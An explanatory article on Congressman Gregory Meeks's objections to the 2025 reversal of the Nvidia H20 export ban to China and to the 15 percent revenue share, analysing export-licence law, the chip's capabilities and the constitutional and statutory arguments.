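# Gregory Meeks's criticism of the 2025 Nvidia H20 sales reversal and the 15 percent revenue share

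## The H20 chip, the April 2025 ban and its reversal

The H20 is an artificial intelligence (AI) chip that the American company Nvidia designed for customers in China. In April 2025 the administration of President Donald Trump stopped Nvidia from selling it there, and stopped AMD, a smaller rival, from selling its comparable chip for the Chinese market, the MI308. In July the administration reversed the decision, and in August it announced that the US government would take 15 percent of the two companies' revenue from these chips in China. Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman from New York, objected that export controls exist to protect national security and that a government may not trade them for diplomatic concessions or money.

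### Meeks's position in Congress

Meeks is the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee has jurisdiction over "the export and licensing of dual-use equipment and technology" (dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses). It is therefore the House committee that oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export controls and decides on licences. Republicans held the House throughout 2025 and 2026, so Meeks could criticise but could not set the committee's agenda. According to ABC News' *‘This is only the beginning’* (2026), he will become chair when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

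The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), under which BIS controls dual-use exports, gives ranking members an unusual power over the agency. Its enforcement provisions require BIS to hand over information obtained in its licensing work "upon the request of the chairman or ranking minority member" of a committee with jurisdiction, so Meeks does not need Republican consent to ask. His office interprets the right as covering licence applications, approvals, the conditions BIS attached and the evidence behind its decision.

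Members may not disclose what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest. A ranking member can demand the file on a chip sale but cannot publish the confidential parts without the committee's approval, and the majority party would normally win that vote.

ECRA also requires the President to notify the committee in advance of any proposed amendment to the export regulations and explain the reasons for it. That duty does not extend to each licence that BIS grants under the regulations. Congress also exempted most of BIS's work under ECRA from the general statutes on public comment and court review of agency decisions, so oversight by committees like Meeks's matters more than it would for an ordinary regulator.

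### How an export licence works

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country. The company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), naming the item, the parties and the intended use. Under BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, officials then assess each party's reliability and any available intelligence on them. Within nine days of registering a complete application, they approve it, return it, give notice that they intend to deny it, or refer it to other departments, mainly Defense, Energy and State.

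Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and BIS treats a failure to respond as consent. If the departments disagree, the case goes first to an interagency Operating Committee, whose chair decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a review board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. The rules allow 90 days for the entire process, although this period can be paused while the applicant answers questions or considers proposed conditions.

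A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and BIS can revoke it without notice. BIS can therefore keep a licence requirement in force and still allow a great deal of trade, or none, by changing how it decides applications. This requires no new regulation, and it is how BIS let Nvidia resume sales of the H20.

In ECRA's statement of policy, Congress allowed export controls "only to the extent necessary" for two broad aims. The first is to restrict items that would "make a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of US security. The second is to significantly further US foreign policy or to meet international obligations. The statement also lists more specific purposes, including preserving American military superiority, strengthening the defence industry and protecting human rights.

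The same statement also requires officials to consider the effect on the US economy before they impose a control. It ties national security to American technological leadership, which "requires that United States persons are competitive in global markets". Its last paragraph allows the authority to be used only to further the listed objectives, which do not include raising revenue. The licensing provisions of the U.S. Code also prohibit any fee for submitting or processing an application, a rule that later became part of the dispute over the 15 percent revenue share.

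### Why Nvidia built the H20

The H20 was Nvidia's second attempt to make an AI chip that US rules would let it sell in China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that BIS restricted the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chips, in October 2022, and that Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower data links between chips. The A800's link speed was cut from 600 gigabytes per second to 400, which put it below the limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later used the H800 for its language model.

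A year later BIS closed that gap. Its October 2023 rules set limits based on a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of silicon area. The A800 and H800 exceeded the new limits. In November Nvidia announced three more chips for China: the H20, L20 and L2. AMD also designed its products for China to fall just below the thresholds. This was legal, and because the thresholds were published, both companies knew exactly how powerful a chip they could sell.

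Nvidia based the H20 on the H100 design, with fewer processing cores but the same fast type of memory, called high-bandwidth memory. Industry analyst Richard Windsor estimated that the H20 had about 14 percent of the H100's computing throughput, Mobile World Live reported. However, FDD's *Reversing Previous Restrictions, Washington Allows NVIDIA To Sell Advanced Chips to China* (2025), a brief from a Washington research institute that opposed the sales, rated the H20's memory as better than the H100's.

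Whether such a chip is weak depends on what its owner wants to do with it. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, over enormous quantities of data, and this takes a great deal of arithmetic. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, is different. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In a conventional model the chip has to read essentially all the weights from memory for each new token. For a single user, the speed limit is therefore roughly

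tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model in memory.

A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each occupies 70 gigabytes. A chip that reads 3.5 terabytes per second can then produce at most 50 tokens per second for one user. Each token takes about two operations per weight, so this speed requires about 7 trillion operations per second. Even a cut-down AI chip can do many times that. Removing six-sevenths of the chip's computing power would therefore hardly slow the output, while halving its memory bandwidth would halve the speed.

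The H20's advantage shrinks when an operator serves many people at once, because the chip then reads the model's weights once for the whole batch and arithmetic speed starts to matter again. The H20 is still well suited to running chatbots, and Chinese companies bought it for that reason. Stephen Nellis of Reuters reported in April 2025 that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent, had been increasing their H20 orders because of demand for DeepSeek's low-cost models.

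The H20 can be used for training as well as inference. Owners can link many of the chips together, and TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a report that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model.

### From the April requirement to the August announcement

In early April 2025, the press reported that the administration had dropped a plan to restrict the H20 after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, according to Data Center Dynamics. But on 9 April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future".

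Nvidia (2025) disclosed both notices in a securities filing. The requirement covered Hong Kong and Macau, countries under US arms embargoes, and companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in any of these places. It also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. The 2023 thresholds were based on processing power, where the H20 was weak, while the new requirement was based on bandwidth, where it was strong. Officials told Nvidia the requirement addressed the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. AMD's MI308 came under the same restrictions.

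This was formally a licence requirement, though it worked as a ban in practice and people usually call it one. Reuters' *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reported at the time that it was unclear how many licences, if any, the government would grant.

The headline figure in that report came from Nvidia's April filing, in which the company forecast charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had already committed to buy. Nvidia (2025) reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion in its quarterly results on 28 May. During that quarter, it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement took effect, about a tenth of its total revenue of $44.1 billion, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 revenue the following quarter.

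Washington and Beijing held trade talks in Geneva in May and in London in June. BIS placed new licence requirements on chip-design software for China in May and lifted them on 2 July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. The H20 licence requirement was still in place then.

Huang then met Trump, and within days, on 14 July, Nvidia announced that it was applying for licences to sell the H20 in China again. It said the government "has assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted". Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* reported this statement and the administration's response. On 15 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI policy, publicly connected the decision with the trade negotiations. AMD said it also planned to resume sales.

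Nvidia later said the government began reviewing the H20 applications only in late July. By that account, the assurance came before the review, which is an odd order for a licensing procedure.

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on China, objected in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 July. According to S&P Global (2025), he wrote that Commerce had been right to ban the H20 and added, "Now it must hold the line." Meeks and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the select committee's senior Democrat, sent Lutnick their own letter on 27 July.

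The terms changed in August. The Financial Times reported on 8 August that the government was issuing H20 licences after another meeting between Huang and Trump. On 10 August it reported that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the H20 and MI308 in China. Trump confirmed the arrangement publicly on 11 August.

By then the Chinese government had also become an obstacle. Its cybersecurity regulator had summoned Nvidia at the end of July over supposed security risks in the H20, and on 12 August Bloomberg reported that the authorities were urging Chinese firms to avoid the chip.

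On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August 2025, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that some Chinese customers had received licences in the preceding weeks but that Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20s under them. She said that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving a 15 percent revenue share, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia left H20 sales to China out of its forecast for the next quarter but estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if the geopolitical problems eased. It had sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China.

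## The July 2025 letter against using chip controls as a bargaining tool

In a letter to Lutnick on 27 July 2025, Meeks and Krishnamoorthi urged him to reverse the H20 decision and to keep trade policy separate from national security policy (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party [CCP] Democrats, 2025). The letter addresses only the exchange of chip sales for Chinese trade concessions, because the revenue share did not become public until two weeks later.

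### The purpose of export controls

They began by quoting ECRA's two broad aims for export controls, one military and one related to foreign policy. They then quoted officials on the H20. Lutnick told Reuters on 15 July, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," in a story that Gulf Daily News carried. China had restricted exports of these rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers depend on. Bessent said the same day that the H20 control was "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", Export Compliance Daily reported. On 23 July, Lutnick said more explicitly that the US had offered to remove the H20 controls if China loosened its restrictions on magnets, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick* (2025).

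The statute supports Meeks's argument less than the letter implies. Foreign policy is one of the two statutory aims the congressmen quoted, and persuading China to release magnets is foreign policy in any ordinary sense. They also described critical minerals as a known vulnerability of the US defence industry. A defender of the deal could therefore say that allowing sales of a mid-range chip in return for magnets also served national security.

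Their policy argument is stronger. If Washington is willing to trade away one security control, Beijing has a reason to bargain for the others. The US had historically kept such controls out of trade negotiations. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote on LinkedIn that China had wanted to make them negotiable for more than 40 years and had "finally succeeded." There was one precedent from Trump's first term. In 2018 he lifted a ban on sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE at President Xi Jinping's request, according to Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*.

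The exchange may not have happened as Lutnick and Bessent described it. On 9 June Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the US might ease controls on other semiconductors but not on the H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls in Exchange for China Easing* (2025). Two days later Bessent told a Senate subcommittee, "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths" (Export Compliance Daily, *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals*, 2025). Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* notes that officials first called the H20 ban a bargaining chip in July, after both rounds of talks had ended.

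The officials may have concealed an offer in June, or they may have invented a trade rationale in July for a decision that Trump had made for other reasons. Meeks and Krishnamoorthi accepted the July account, which was reasonable because the people giving it had conducted the negotiations. Other Democrats did not accept it. Two days after the Meeks and Krishnamoorthi letter, Shaheen (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, complained to Lutnick that the US had eased the controls "seemingly without securing anything in return".

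### Security control or leverage

The letter's best-constructed argument is that either the H20 threatened national security and the administration had given up a real protection for the sake of trade talks, or the chip posed no such threat and the administration had restricted a major American company to gain leverage. Meeks and Krishnamoorthi added that officials must have misled Congress about their intentions in either April or July.

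But both decisions might have been sincere if the facts changed between them. On 15 July, Bessent suggested that they had, saying the US could license the H20 because Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers "already have an equivalent chip". Lutnick said the following week that the administration had at first considered the H20 "a pretty powerful chip", but that it had since fallen to fourth best in Nvidia's range and was comparable to Huawei's best.

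Three months is a short time for this to happen, and neither man's reported remarks identify a Huawei product that had appeared since April. On 11 June Bessent called the H20 "a very upper-end chip", but on 15 July Sacks called the same chip "a heavily deprecated chip". When Bloomberg's interviewer asked Bessent why the administration had changed its mind, he could have said that the facts had changed, but he cited leverage instead, with the remark about the negotiating chip.

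A better defence is that the administration weighed the same facts differently. It might have decided in April that the H20 was too useful to China, then accepted Nvidia's argument that a ban would do more for Huawei. The Commerce Department came close to this defence in its reply to a group of Democratic senators. A spokesperson told Combs (2025), in *Nvidia defends H20 GPU sales to China amid criticism from Democratic senators*, that the Biden administration had never restricted the H20, that Trump's was the first to require a licence, and that officials would now weigh "both the benefits and the costs" of each export. If the administration did change its mind this way, it misled no one, but it also had no reason to mention magnets.

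Giving up a real security control can also be justified. States do it in arms control treaties when they expect to receive something worth more. Lutnick acknowledged a limit, saying the US would not sell China its best chips, but he called the H20's position relative to that limit "nuanced". Bessent went further in August, saying the US could negotiate over the H20 because the chip posed no national security issue, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent Nvidia AMD Chip Arrangement Could Be Beta Test for Future Export* (2025). If he was right, the US was not selling out its security, but the April requirement is then open to the charge that it was not a real security control. Officials had justified that requirement by the risk of Chinese supercomputers, and it had cost Nvidia billions of dollars.

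### Whether Huawei had caught up

Much therefore depends on how the H20 compared with what Huawei could supply. The letter mentions Bessent's claim about an equivalent chip only as evidence of dishonesty, but the administration's case deserves fuller consideration.

Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China* reported that Lutnick told CNBC the US did not sell China "our best stuff, not our second best stuff, not even our third best". *White House Adviser Defends Nvidia Chip Sales to China Amid Bipartisan Skepticism* (Pan, 2025) described an interview in which Hassett argued that if American companies withheld even their fourth-best chip, Chinese firms would buy from Huawei, giving it revenue and a large customer base. He said that if China could not buy American chips, it would design its own, and those might become the world standard. Bessent feared "a digital Belt and Road", a reference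 to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

Nvidia's CUDA software makes the argument more plausible. Developers use it to program Nvidia's chips, and Rhodium Group considered it far easier to deploy and maintain than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. A company that has built its systems on CUDA must redo much of that work to switch. Lutnick wanted to sell enough chips that Chinese "developers get addicted to the American technology stack", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China*. Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025) reported that Sacks said the sales would deprive Huawei of market share. Nvidia said that the H20 "does not enhance anyone's military capabilities" and that the government could see and control every sale.

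These claims are hard to reconcile. If Huawei already offers an equivalent, H20 sales give China little, but Chinese developers also have little reason to remain dependent on Nvidia. If those developers still need Nvidia, the sales give them something they cannot get at home. CUDA partly reconciles the claims, because chips with similar hardware can differ greatly in usefulness. But then Huawei's chip is not really equivalent for the developers who would have to use it.

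Moolenaar, a Republican with no partisan reason to attack the reversal, disputed the hardware claim in a letter to Lutnick on 18 July (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He said that ranking the H20 against other American chips was "the wrong comparison", and that it should be compared with chips that China's own industry could supply in quantity. By that standard, he wrote, the H20 significantly outperformed anything Huawei could make, particularly in high-bandwidth memory. He gave no figures for arithmetic speed, the H20's weak point, so "anything" may be too broad, though memory matters more for inference.

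Moolenaar also wrote that Tencent had reportedly trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. He thought this had almost certainly required a computing cluster of more than 200 petaflops (200 quadrillion operations per second), or about 4,550 H20s. That is enough to meet the US definition of a supercomputer, the risk officials had cited to Nvidia in April. He wrote that H20s had also "directly enabled" DeepSeek's R1, a model that needs a great deal of inference because it works through long chains of reasoning. His committee's investigation found that DeepSeek had access to roughly 30,000 H20s, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership*.

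DeepSeek's access to 30,000 H20s shows that a leading Chinese developer found the supposedly obsolete chip worth having in large numbers. It does not establish how much the H20s contributed to R1, or whether DeepSeek could have managed without them. Rhodium Group noted that the company had trained its model on Nvidia chips that Chinese firms could no longer legally buy.

Moolenaar's most damaging evidence was the administration's own estimate of Huawei's output. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 12 June that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend AI chips in 2025 would be "at or below 200,000". Moolenaar pointed out that xAI's Colossus, a single American data centre, already contained more processors than that. At that volume, Huawei's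 chips could not have replaced the H20 even if they had matched it exactly.

Kessler did warn against "a false sense of security", because China was catching up quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). His estimate was disputed. Rhodium Group cited projections of 700,000 or more, including chips made with components that Huawei had illicitly obtained through other companies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Those components are a poor measure of what China can make for itself. In a December 2025 letter, also published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), Moolenaar cited an analysis by the semiconductor research company TechInsights that traced the critical parts of Huawei's flagship 910C chip to TSMC and two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix.

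The gap in output was still large a year later. David Feith, a former National Security Council official who favours strict controls, cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026 (Feith, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*). He also said that Huawei's newest chip still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. But the H100 has far more computing power than the H20, so Huawei's chip could trail the H100 and still be better than the H20. The evidence against Bessent's claim is therefore much stronger on how much Huawei can produce than on how good its chips are.

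Moolenaar and Lutnick were closer on policy than their dispute suggests. Moolenaar accepted that H20 sales could spread American technology and fund Nvidia's research. He proposed a floating limit, set slightly above what Chinese companies could make. Lutnick said he wanted to stay "one step ahead" of what China could build. They disagreed mainly about how far ahead of Chinese chips the H20 was, and Kessler's figures support Moolenaar's position.

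The sales were also a gamble that China would become dependent on American chips, which Rhodium Group doubted from the start. If Washington permits better chips whenever Huawei improves, Beijing has another reason to support Huawei. By December 2025, Sacks was conceding part of the point. Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) quoted him on China's response to the more powerful H200: "They're rejecting our chips."

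### Kessler's testimony

In the letter's most serious accusation, Meeks and Krishnamoorthi wrote that Lutnick's and Bessent's July remarks contradicted Kessler's sworn testimony of 12 June. Meeks had asked Kessler then whether any of the controls he approved were meant to strengthen "the Administration's leverage" in trade negotiations. Kessler denied it, saying that BIS's decisions to impose controls were "based on an assessment of what would promote national security and foreign policy interests".

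On the H20 alone, Lutnick's and Bessent's statements do not clearly contradict Kessler's testimony. Kessler was explaining why BIS imposes controls, whereas Lutnick was describing an offer to lift one. An official can restrict a chip because it is dangerous, and a colleague can later trade the restriction away. Lutnick's account that the administration restricted the H20 because it seemed powerful is consistent with Kessler's testimony. Bessent said negotiators had used the control in Geneva and London, but he did not say BIS had imposed it for that purpose. Kessler's reference to "foreign policy interests" was also broad enough to cover a good deal of bargaining. On this point, the press release from Meeks's office, *House Foreign Affairs Committee Ranking Member Meeks and Krishnamoorthi to Trump Administration* (2025), was more careful than the letter it accompanied. It stated that the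 reversal "appears to contradict" the testimony.

The congressmen did not use better evidence that was available. Meeks had asked about any export controls, and in May BIS had imposed several others, including on chip-design software, jet engine technology and ethane. Transport Topics reported that officials did this to bring China back to the negotiating table. On 11 June, the day before Kessler testified, Lutnick said on CNBC that when China imposed its magnet restrictions, "we put in ours". He said that if China wanted to annoy the United States, Trump's America was "strong enough to annoy you back equally".

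BIS had told the software maker Cadence that shipments posed an unacceptable risk of military use in China, and had told companies that the ethane restrictions were a response to China's policy of combining civilian and military industry. Yet it dropped the software requirement within weeks, once China gave way on magnets. Meeks had asked why BIS imposed controls, and this sequence is hard to reconcile with Kessler's answer. It does not prove that Kessler lied. He may have sincerely judged that the restrictions served foreign policy, or Lutnick, not Kessler, may have been the one seeking leverage. Meeks questioned Kessler again about controls as trade leverage at a hearing in July 2026, according to Legis1.

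### The decision to reverse the ban

Meeks and Krishnamoorthi also cited a New York Times report that Trump had decided to remove the H20 restrictions by the end of an hour-long meeting with Huang. They wrote that this "would indicate" he had not consulted the secretaries of commerce, defense, state and energy or obtained their approval. The press release presented the lack of consultation as something the New York Times had reported, although in the letter it was the congressmen's own inference.

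The inference is weak because a president can make up his mind at the end of a meeting after weeks of advice. It also conflicts with the letter's opening argument that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had put the H20 into the trade deal himself. If he had, he almost certainly knew that lifting the ban was under consideration. Pan reported that on 30 July Hassett said "President Trump and his team" had made the decision after "very, very careful scrutiny". Hassett did not say which departments had taken part.

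Two other facts strengthen the complaint. Nvidia was assured of licences before the review of its applications began, so the Commerce Department promised to consider "the views of experts across the US Government" only after the company had been told the result. And according to Transport Topics, BIS sometimes imposed the May restrictions without informing other agencies that normally take part. Trump had the authority to decide, since the President is the final authority in the licensing system, but an expert review has little purpose if the applicant already knows the outcome.

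Moolenaar's letter was more useful here. He asked for a briefing by 8 August on how many H20s would go to China and to whom, what had changed since April, and how much the Chinese military would gain if buyers diverted the chips. A proper review would have answered these questions. Shaheen also sent specific questions with a deadline. Meeks and Krishnamoorthi requested no documents and set no date for a reply, although ECRA gave Meeks the right to demand licensing records.

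### Credibility with allies

Finally, Meeks and Krishnamoorthi warned that allies whose companies also sell advanced technology to China might now "question our sincerity" when Washington asked them to give up sales for the sake of common security. Padilla made the same point, asking why allies should accept tougher restrictions "when the U.S. is prepared to trade them away". The US particularly needs Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking machines, since their manufacturers compete with American ones.

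Meeks had worried about cooperation with allies on export controls since the spring. In March, Kessler said he would avoid lengthy formal talks with allies and simply tell them which restrictions he wanted. Meeks responded, "We need greater cooperation with partners on export controls, not less," according to Export Compliance Daily's *Democratic Lawmakers Fear BIS Will Harm Export Controls by Cutting Consultations* (2025). In May, he and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told Lutnick that partners would hedge towards China if the US tried to bully them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Democrats Probing BIS Plan to Pivot Away From Export Control Forums* (2025).

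The administration's defenders mostly talked about other countries, those that might buy Chinese chips if American ones were unavailable. That leaves unanswered why a Dutch or Japanese government should forgo sales. Feith testified in June 2026 that US negotiations with allies over chipmaking equipment had "not yet yielded results" and that Japanese and Dutch suppliers were still selling to China. His testimony is consistent with Meeks's warning but does not confirm it, because those governments had commercial reasons to resist before the H20 reversal and Feith did not blame the reversal.

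The evidence is firmer for the related warning that Beijing would learn to bargain over security controls. In 2025 the Commerce Department introduced a rule extending its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business at least half owned by those companies. As Feith told the senators, the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation.

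## The 15 percent revenue share and whether it was lawful

The 15 percent charge that the government announced in August 2025 applied to revenue, not profit, so Nvidia and AMD would owe it even on chips they sold at a loss.

### How the administration defended the payment

Trump presented the arrangement as a bargain he had struck with Huang. At a White House news conference on 11 August, he said Huang had asked him to ease the export restrictions (Ruwitch, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%*, 2025). Trump said he had first wanted 20 percent and that Huang had talked him down to 15 (Associated Press, *‘We negotiated a little deal’*, 2025). If Nvidia had made the $8 billion of H20 sales it expected to lose in a single quarter, the five-point reduction would have saved it $400 million.

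His main defence was that the H20 was "obsolete", so the United States was giving up little by selling it. Fortune (2025) reported that Bessent was soon presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China.

The administration offered much less in defence of the deal's legality. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said on 12 August that the Commerce Department was still working out the deal's legality and mechanics. The President had therefore announced the payment before his officials had settled whether the government could collect it.

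The defence that the H20 is "obsolete" is hard to reconcile with the 15 percent charge. If the chip were harmless, there would be no need to restrict it, and Nvidia would be paying to remove an unnecessary restriction.

### What Meeks and other Democrats objected to

As soon as Trump confirmed the deal, Krishnamoorthi, who had signed the July letter with Meeks, called it "a dangerous misuse of export controls" and said he would seek answers about its legal basis, the Associated Press reported.

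Meeks and Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, made two objections to charging for export licences in a letter to Lutnick on 12 January 2026 (Office of Rep. Amo, 2026). The letter came five months after the H20 deal and concerned the later 25 percent charge on the H200, but both objections also apply to the H20. The congressmen wrote that the charge was "likely illegal" because ECRA forbids fees in connection with the approval of export licences. They also called it a "perverse incentive", since a government that wants the money has a reason to approve more sales than national security allows. They asked Lutnick how the administration would charge the fee despite the prohibition and what it would do with the revenue. Their legal argument relied on ECRA alone and did not mention the Constitution.

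Other Democrats had made similar arguments about the H20 itself. Six senior senators, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Trump on 15 August 2025 that the payment might violate both the Constitution and the ban on licence fees. They called it "a commission on a sale" to America's main competitor (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China*, 2025).

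On 11 September, 15 Democrats on the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, asked Trump for the legal and constitutional basis of the charge. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025), cites the July letter from Meeks and Krishnamoorthi on the danger of using export controls as a bargaining tool. They went further, arguing that if a chip threatens national security, no percentage of its sales can justify exporting it.

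### The ban on licence fees

The simpler objection is statutory. Under 50 U.S.C. 4815(c), "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. A defender of the deal could argue that Congress meant charges for paperwork. Nvidia would owe its 15 percent only after it had received a licence and made a sale, so the money would not pay for the consideration of an application.

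That reading is possible but strained. "In connection with" is broad language, and the Congressional Research Service describes the provision as a ban on fees for issuing licences as well as for considering them. Trump himself also linked the payment to the licence. In a remark that the Ways and Means Democrats quoted, he recalled telling Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something", because he was giving Nvidia "a release".

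The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, so the executive branch needs a statute before it can demand a share of a company's revenue. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the most likely source of that authority, does not list raising revenue among its purposes.

### Tax or user fee

The constitutional objection depends on whether the 15 percent share was a tax or duty on exports. The Export Clause reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has long allowed the government to charge exporters for services it provides them, and three of its decisions show roughly how to distinguish those charges from prohibited taxes.

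In *Pace v. Burgess* (1876) the Court upheld a 25-cent stamp required on each package of exported tobacco. The stamp helped prevent fraud, and its price did not depend on the quantity or value of the tobacco. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), which the Ways and Means Democrats cited, the Court struck down a tax on insurance premiums as it applied to policies covering exported goods, even though Congress had not aimed the tax at exports. Two years later, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, the Court unanimously rejected a harbour charge of 0.125 percent of the value of exported cargo. The government called it a user fee, but the justices said that such a fee must fairly match the exporter's use of the service and that the value of cargo is a poor measure of harbour use.

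The 15 percent revenue share looks far more like the harbour charge than the tobacco stamp, and its rate is 120 times that of the harbour charge. Suppose Nvidia applied for two licences, one to sell $10 million of H20s and one to sell $100 million. Officials might do much the same work on each, but Nvidia would owe $1.5 million on the first and $15 million on the second. Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, told the Associated Press that the charge was about as standard as a tax gets, whatever the administration called it.

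In *Peck & Co. v. Lowe* (1918), the Court also let Congress tax exporters' net income, but that was a general income tax, while the revenue share applied only to particular exports to one country.

### Possible defences

If the government's power to ban H20 exports also let it charge for permission to export them, the Export Clause would protect very little. Congress could ban the export of any product and then sell exemptions, which would raise the same money as the tax the clause forbids.

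A second defence is that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay. The federal government can accept gifts, and a company may give it money for any reason. But a payment is hardly a gift if the company needs a licence and the President asks for money in return. Courts often refuse to let the government make a benefit conditional on something the Constitution forbids it to demand directly. The defence would be stronger if the licences did not depend on payment, and Nvidia's account supports this, since it says it received licences without paying.

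The government's best constitutional defence would be to argue that H20s shipped directly from Taiwan to China were never exported from a US state. The Export Clause protects articles exported "from any State", and Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. US export controls reach these chips because they embody American technology, but the clause was written about goods leaving American soil. The argument would fail for any chips that passed through the United States on the way. It also doesn't address the statutory ban on licence fees, which applies to the application wherever the chip was made. The statutory objection is therefore safer, and Amo and Meeks chose it.

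### Who could sue

A company that pays an unlawful federal charge can sue to get its money back, as IBM and U.S. Shoe did. Nvidia and AMD would have had the clearest claims, but also a strong reason not to sue, because they would need the same administration's approval for their next chip.

Other plaintiffs would struggle. An American rival would have to show that the charge harmed it, but a charge on Nvidia would more likely help it. Nvidia warned investors in August 2025 that a request for a share of revenue "may subject us to litigation" and benefit competitors who did not have to pay (Crouse, 2025, *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales*). Shareholders might have sued if directors had handed over money that the company did not owe. Federal courts seldom hear suits from taxpayers or individual members of Congress who object to government conduct, so Meeks had little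 prospect of challenging the arrangement in court himself and was left with oversight and legislation.

### How large the incentive was

Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of H20 sales in one quarter. A 15 percent share of those sales would have brought the government $1.2 billion, or $4.8 billion over a year if sales continued at that pace. In August, Nvidia more cautiously estimated H20 sales of $2 billion to $5 billion for the next quarter, which would give the government $300 million to $750 million.

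The government would have received $150 million from each additional billion dollars of approved sales, but the harm from a somewhat better-equipped Chinese military or AI industry would not appear in any budget. This imbalance worried Amo and Meeks. Scissors said that risking national security for tax revenue was "effectively the same as cutting the defense budget".

The incentive may have been weaker than these sums suggest. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so even $4.8 billion would have been less than a tenth of one percent of its budget. The officials who review licences had no evident personal stake in the money. Any pressure was more likely to come from the president, who had haggled over the rate himself and regarded the payment as an achievement.

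The charge could also have reduced sales. If Nvidia had raised its prices to cover the 15 percent, Chinese customers would probably have bought fewer H20s than under free licences. The government has a perverse incentive to approve sales when the alternative is a ban, because only approval brings in money. But the publicly known timeline does not suggest that revenue caused the H20 reversal, since the government had assured Nvidia of licences weeks before the 15 percent became public. The incentive argument is more useful as a warning about later decisions.

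### Nvidia's refusal to pay

Nvidia initially responded to the deal by telling the Associated Press that it followed the rules the US government set. But by the end of August its finance chief, Colette Kress, had told Bloomberg, in an interview that Crouse quoted, "If nothing shows up, I've got licenses." She said she did not have to pay the 15 percent until she saw "a true regulatory document".

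Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, gave the fuller explanation to Meeks and three other lawmakers on 2 December 2026. He testified under oath, and the committees published the transcript five days later, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026). *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) quotes Teter as saying that the administration had expressed "an intent or expectation" that Nvidia would pay 15 percent of its H20 revenue. He said he had told officials that Nvidia would not pay, because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing." He then cited ECRA's ban on licence fees and the Constitution's ban on taxing exports. He said of the H20s that Nvidia did ship, "we didn't pay any 15 percent".

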